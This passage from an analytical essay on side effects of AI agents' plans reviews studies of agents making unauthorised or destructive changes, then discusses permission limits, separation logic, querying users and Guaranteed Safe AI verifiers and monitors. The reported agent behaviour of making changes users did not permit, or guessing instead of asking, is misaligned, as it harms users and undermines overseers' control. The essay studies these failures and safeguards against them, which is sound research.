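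Adding the labels made no measurable difference for any of the eight models tested, seven small open ones and Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's unrequested destructive calls went from 201 to 193, while those of Qwen3-8B went from 256 to 301. The agents weren't instructed to use the labels, and Kovalenko and Redchych didn't test whether an instruction would help. Many of the labels may also have added no information, since deleting a file is obviously destructive. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will be careful just because it has been given the relevant information.

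### Agents in the office

The office study, *Task Success Is Not Enough*, measures only what agents do. Its 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The program that decides this, which the researchers call an oracle, uses no language model. It works as follows:

1. It collects every successful change the agent made, with the tool, the item, the fields changed and whether anyone outside the organisation could see it.
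2. It repeats these changes on a copy of the starting state and checks whether the goal holds.
3. It checks the changes against the list of permitted ones.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client who has complained about a technical fault, which also has an internal support ticket. The permitted list contains only the reply, but four of the 11 models also added a comment to the ticket. A test that checked only whether the model replied to the client would have passed all four.

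The researchers varied how the items were connected. In "dependent" tasks, the item belongs to something larger, such as a weekly series of meetings. In "cross-tool" tasks, related items sit in different tools, like the email and the ticket. Both kinds of task had about twice as many runs with unauthorised changes as tasks with a more isolated item. Agents seem to have trouble with connected records, much as a careless modeller forgets that moving a cup also moves the spoon in it.

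But separating out the ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask first, gives a different picture:

| Type of task | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Dependent | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Reachable by outsiders | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Cross-tool | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

(The last column follows from the other two and the number of tasks of each type.)

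Connected records led to more unauthorised changes than isolated ones only when the request was ambiguous and agents guessed what the user meant instead of asking. This difference may be partly an accident of the design, because the researchers built all 45 ambiguous tasks from only 11 templates.

Most of these failures have little to do with prediction. An agent that comments on a ticket doesn't need foresight to know that the ticket will change. Its mistake, if it is one, is about what the user allowed. The closest thing to a ramification is a task where moving a meeting might lead the agent to send unrequested invitations to outside partners. Tasks of this kind had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, 6.5%.

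The researchers also changed the agents' instructions on 115 of the harder tasks. Telling GPT-5.4 to list its intended changes before making them reduced the share of runs with unauthorised changes from 18.3% to 13.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling it to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named reduced the share to 5.2%, but it then met the goal in 79.1% of runs instead of 95.7%.

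### What the answer key contains

Each of these studies tests a different ability, and each relies on someone having settled the right answers beforehand:

| Study | What it mainly measures | Where the right answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues, true or false | knowing an effect when asked | the rules of eight small worlds |
| Handa and colleagues, free answers | volunteering effects | the same rules |
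| *ProRAC* | knowing an effect when asked | mostly the same kind of rules |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* | picking relevant facts from a list | a scoring guide for one scenario |
| Zhao and colleagues, forecasts | predicting violations when asked | the safety rules of two benchmarks |
| Zhao and colleagues, guardrails | acting on a forecast | the same safety rules |
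| Kovalenko and Redchych | acting on information about tools | simulated services and a reference solution |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | acting within permission | a list of permitted changes |

Free answers come closest to what we want from a list of side effects, but even they don't test whether a model can cope with an open world. Suppose the answer key for the extension lead lists only the freezer and the fish tank heater, so a model that names both gets full marks. If another model adds that the lead also powers the router, so the alarm system will go offline, the examiner has to ignore this or mark it wrong.

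A longer key would catch more omissions, but it would still contain only what the people who wrote it had thought of or observed. A model can also learn a published key during training, which makes its score even weaker evidence of how it would do on a flat that nobody has described. Although one missed effect proves that a model's list is incomplete, full marks prove only that the list contains everything in the key.

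## What can a list of side effects establish before a plan is approved?

A list of side effects can support at most a conditional claim that these are the plan's effects, given the vocabulary, facts, rules, baseline and horizon used. The people who approve the plan have no list known to be correct to check it against.

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and an AI agent proposes deleting every log file in the archive folder that is more than 90 days old. The agent's model includes a rule that the monthly audit job fails if any log from the past year is missing. The billing team also has a program that looks up old logs when a customer disputes an invoice, but nobody has told the agent's designers about it.

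| Effect | How the agent finds it | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 files disappear, which frees 400 GB | The description of the delete action | Yes |
| The audit job fails on the first of next month | The rule about the audit job | Yes |
| The billing team can't check disputed invoices | No rule covers it | No |

An approver can question each condition. For instance, if the horizon is the end of the day, the list omits the audit failure. These questions can lead to a better plan, such as keeping a full year of logs. But the list isn't evidence that the plan has no other effects, because the agent would have produced the same list whether or not the billing program existed.

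### Limiting what the plan can touch

The agent's model also implies that the clean-up leaves the customer database alone. This is only an inference from the law of inertia, and a bug in the clean-up script could make it false. The company can prevent the script from changing the database by running it from an account that has permission to change files only in the archive. The operating system then blocks any such change, so the approver has to trust the operating system instead of the script.

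Software verification, the practice of proving that programs meet their specifications, uses similar limits. A specification often consists of a precondition, which must hold before a procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. If the postcondition for the clean-up is that the archive contains no log more than 90 days old, a script that also wipes the customer database would satisfy it.

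Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, discuss this gap. A common remedy is a "modifies" clause, which lists everything a procedure may change:

- **Modifies:** the archive.
- **Ensures:** the archive contains no log more than 90 days old.

A script that wipes the database now violates the specification. But a modifies clause only permits changes, so the frame problem remains for the logs inside the archive. A script that deletes every log, including yesterday's, satisfies both lines. We need a third line stating that newer logs stay unchanged.

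Borgida and colleagues, including the Reiter of the successor state axioms, adapted explanation closure axioms to procedures. Under such an axiom, for example, a customer's address changes only if someone runs the procedure for updating addresses.

### The frame rule

When a program changes memory, it can be hard to tell whether two names refer to the same cell. Suppose cell y contains 3 and the program writes 5 into cell x. We can't conclude that y still contains 3, because x and y might be two names for one cell.

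Separation logic deals with this by adding a new kind of "and". The formula P ∗ R means that the memory in question splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The formula {P} C {Q} means that if program C starts in memory that satisfies P, it doesn't touch any existing memory outside that part, and Q is true of the result if C finishes. O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang described a rule for extending such a proof to a larger memory, now called the frame rule:

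**From {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C doesn't assign to any variable that occurs free in R.**

Let P be "cell x contains 3", Q be "cell x contains 5" and R be "cell y contains 3". Once we have proved that the program turns P into Q, the rule implies that y still contains 3, because ∗ guarantees that x and y are different cells.

The side condition is necessary because ∗ divides memory cells but not the program's variables. Suppose R is "cell y contains the value of n", and the program sets n to 7. R may now be false even though the program never touched cell y.

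O'Hearn (2019) writes in *Separation Logic* that the frame rule's name is a homage to the frame problem in artificial intelligence. He illustrates the rule with a procedure that deletes a tree of linked records by deleting the left branch, then the right branch, and finally the root. The procedure's specification mentions only the tree. When the procedure calls itself to delete the left branch, the frame rule implies that the right branch and the root are still there. Without the rule, the specification would need something like frame axioms for the rest of the memory.

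This differs from assuming inertia, because a proof of {P} C {Q} must show that the program stays within its part of memory. According to O'Hearn, researchers have used separation logic to verify a file system that survives crashes and the core of a commercial operating system. Infer, an automatic tool based on the logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook.

An extension called concurrent separation logic covers programs that run at the same time. If each program has its own part of memory, we can verify each one alone and combine the results. This removes one difficulty Schubert raised for frame axioms, that someone else may act in the meantime, but only where we can keep the programs' memory separate.

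### Programs that needed the files

We can apply the same reasoning to the server's storage, with P describing the archive and R describing everything else. We can then correctly prove that the billing program's code and records are unchanged, but the program still fails at the next disputed invoice.

The frame rule still holds, but it implies nothing about whether the billing program can check an invoice. That depends partly on what is in the archive, so it can't be part of R, which covers only facts about the rest of the storage. An approver may mistake "nothing outside the archive changes" for "nothing outside the archive is affected".

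Read permissions help identify which programs an action might affect. Suppose only three accounts can read the archive: those of the audit job, the billing program and an old dashboard. Any program that fails because it can't find a log must be using one of these accounts, even if the model has no rule about that program. The agent can therefore list all three as possibly affected and check with their owners.

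However, this list covers only direct effects. It leaves out a customer who waits longer for a refund because the billing program failed. It also leaves out effects that don't involve reading the logs. For example, the clean-up could trigger another program that makes large backups whenever the disk has more than 300 GB free. If every account on the server can read the archive, the list of possibly affected programs is too long to be much use.

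### Watching for broken promises

The agent can also state what it expects *not* to happen, in a form that someone can check while the plan is running:

- No file outside the archive changes.
- No program tries to open a deleted log.
- No more jobs fail than in a normal month.

The last two claims don't name any particular program, so checking them can reveal effects that the model has no rule for. If the billing program tries to open a deleted log, the second claim is false, and the operating system can report the attempt even though the agent doesn't know that the billing program exists.

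Detecting a problem helps most if someone can still reverse it. Instead of deleting the logs, the agent could move them to a holding folder for 35 days and restore them if a claim turns out to be wrong. The audit job runs every month, so the problem with it would show up in that time. But if disputed invoices come up at random, on average once every 60 days, there is a 56% chance (e^(−35/60)) that none comes up in the 35 days before the agent deletes the logs for good. Reducing that chance to 5% would require keeping them for about 180 days. Keeping the logs also takes up space, unless the company moves them to another disk.

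Checking afterwards is too late for some actions, such as sending an email, which nobody can reliably take back once a client has read it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* compares an agent's changes with its permissions only after the run has ended. In that study, 7.6% of all runs included an unauthorised change that people outside the organisation could see. These made up half of the runs with any unauthorised change. An agent's software could make the same comparison before each action, since it already has the requested tool and target.

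### Which questions are worth asking?

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how an agent can ask its user fewer questions about a plan's side effects. If the agent asked about every feature of the world that the plan might change, the user would soon stop reading the questions. The agent instead sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user says otherwise.

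In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it can. Its main options, from fastest to slowest, are:

| Route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | carpet |
| Move box 1 and open door 2 | box 1, door 2 |
| Move box 2 and open door 2 | box 2, door 2 |
| Walk around the boxes and open door 2 | door 2 |

The building also has a third box and a third door. Whatever the user allows, the robot's best route never changes either of them, so it needn't ask about them. The agent finds the features that matter as follows:

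1. Find the best plan if the agent may change every unknown feature, and call the features this plan changes relevant.
2. Forbid some set of relevant features, find the best plan that remains, and add any new features it changes to the relevant ones.
3. Repeat step 2 until every set of relevant features has had its turn.

The agent can skip a set if it has already found the best plan for a smaller set and that plan doesn't change anything in the larger one. In the example, the agent can skip 11 of the 16 sets, so it plans only five times. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every plan that could be best under some combination of answers.

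If the agent may ask only once, about at most k features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of a question is how much better the agent could have done by asking a different question of the same size. Suppose the old logs consist of 250 GB of access logs, 100 GB of error logs and 50 GB of debug logs, and the agent may ask whether it can delete one of these kinds:

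- **Access logs:** in the worst case, the answer is no, but the agent could have deleted the error logs. The regret is 100 GB.
- **Error logs:** in the worst case, the answer is no, but the agent could have deleted the access logs. The regret is 250 GB.
- **Debug logs:** the worst case is the same as for the error logs, with a regret of 250 GB.

The agent therefore asks about the access logs. In simulated navigation tasks, the method found questions much faster than a more exhaustive search did, and its questions were better than those from the best heuristic known at the time. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the agent starts without a safe plan and has to ask questions to find one.

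An agent that considers only the worst case ignores how likely each answer is. If there is a 5% chance that it is allowed to delete the access logs and an 80% chance that it is allowed to delete the error logs, asking about the access logs frees 12.5 GB on average, while asking about the error logs frees 80 GB.

The method also assumes that the agent has a complete model of what its actions do, and lacks only the user's preferences. Our agent has no feature for the billing program, so it can't ask whether it may break that program. But it can ask whether it may delete the access logs, and the person who answers may know that the billing team needs them. I think the best reason to ask people is that they may know things that aren't in the model. The agent should therefore ask the people who use the logs, who may not include the person who requested the clean-up.

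*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents whose models leave out side effects, such as a robot that doesn't know that pushing a box over a rug dirties it. It proposes that the agent learn from users' feedback, which usually requires someone to notice the side effect first, or that people change the environment so that the side effect does less damage.

### Approval based on a world model

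Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings,
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects, and
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

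For the server, the specification might be that the clean-up doesn't cause any program to fail. The verifier would reject the original plan because of the audit job, and it would approve a plan that keeps a year of logs. If the billing program needs older logs, it will break even though the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. This is the causal completeness assumption again, limited to relevant effects. The limit makes the task much easier, because a model for this specification can leave out the colour of the server room's walls. But deciding which effects are relevant still requires knowing which programs use the logs.

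They also recommend overestimating the possible effects where feasible. One way is to give the model a set of possible behaviours for anything hard to predict, such as a person, and have the verifier check every one. In our example, the model could include the possibility that any account with permission to read the archive needs any of the logs. The verifier would then reject the deletion until the billing team's answer ruled that possibility out. This catches the effect that no rule covers, but it also blocks many harmless plans.

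Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough, and they give three replies.

A guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If a proof covers n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step given that it was right at all the earlier ones, the plan meets the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, a plan with 100 steps gets a guarantee of only 37%. To guarantee 99% for the same plan, ε has to be about one in 10,000. But ε can't be calculated from the model, because it has to include the effects that the model leaves out. It has to be estimated from other evidence, for instance a record of how often similar models turned out to be wrong.

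They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is reasonable for harm the system plans but weaker for side effects, because a system can carry out a plan reliably without modeling everything the plan affects. Our agent can delete 9,000 files without a mistake even if its world model leaves out billing.

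Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a real advantage for the rules in the model, but an omission is an assumption that nobody wrote down. The agent's model has no line saying that the billing team doesn't need old logs, so a regulator who reads every line may still not think to ask whether the team needs them. Moving the logs to a holding folder tests that assumption even if nobody has thought of it, provided a dispute comes up in time.

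Dalrymple and colleagues suggest supplementing the proof by monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong. If such signs appear, a simpler backup system would take over, since one can't just turn off the controller of a moving car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it stops unless the verifier approves it again. Some of the early applications they propose, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, avoid most of the modelling problem. Like the archive account's permissions, they restrict what can happen, so the proof needs fewer predictions about the rest of the world.

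The predictive gate that Zhao and colleagues tested, with mixed results, is a much weaker design because its world model is a language model and it provides no proof or bound. In a further test, they kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent but had other models make the predictions. The gate again improved safety, but the agent completed less of its work, so the trade-off wasn't only due to one model checking itself. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and put a trained black-box simulator, the closest match to this gate, at level 1. The mixed results are therefore only weak evidence about level 3 models, in which human experts have checked every cause and effect.
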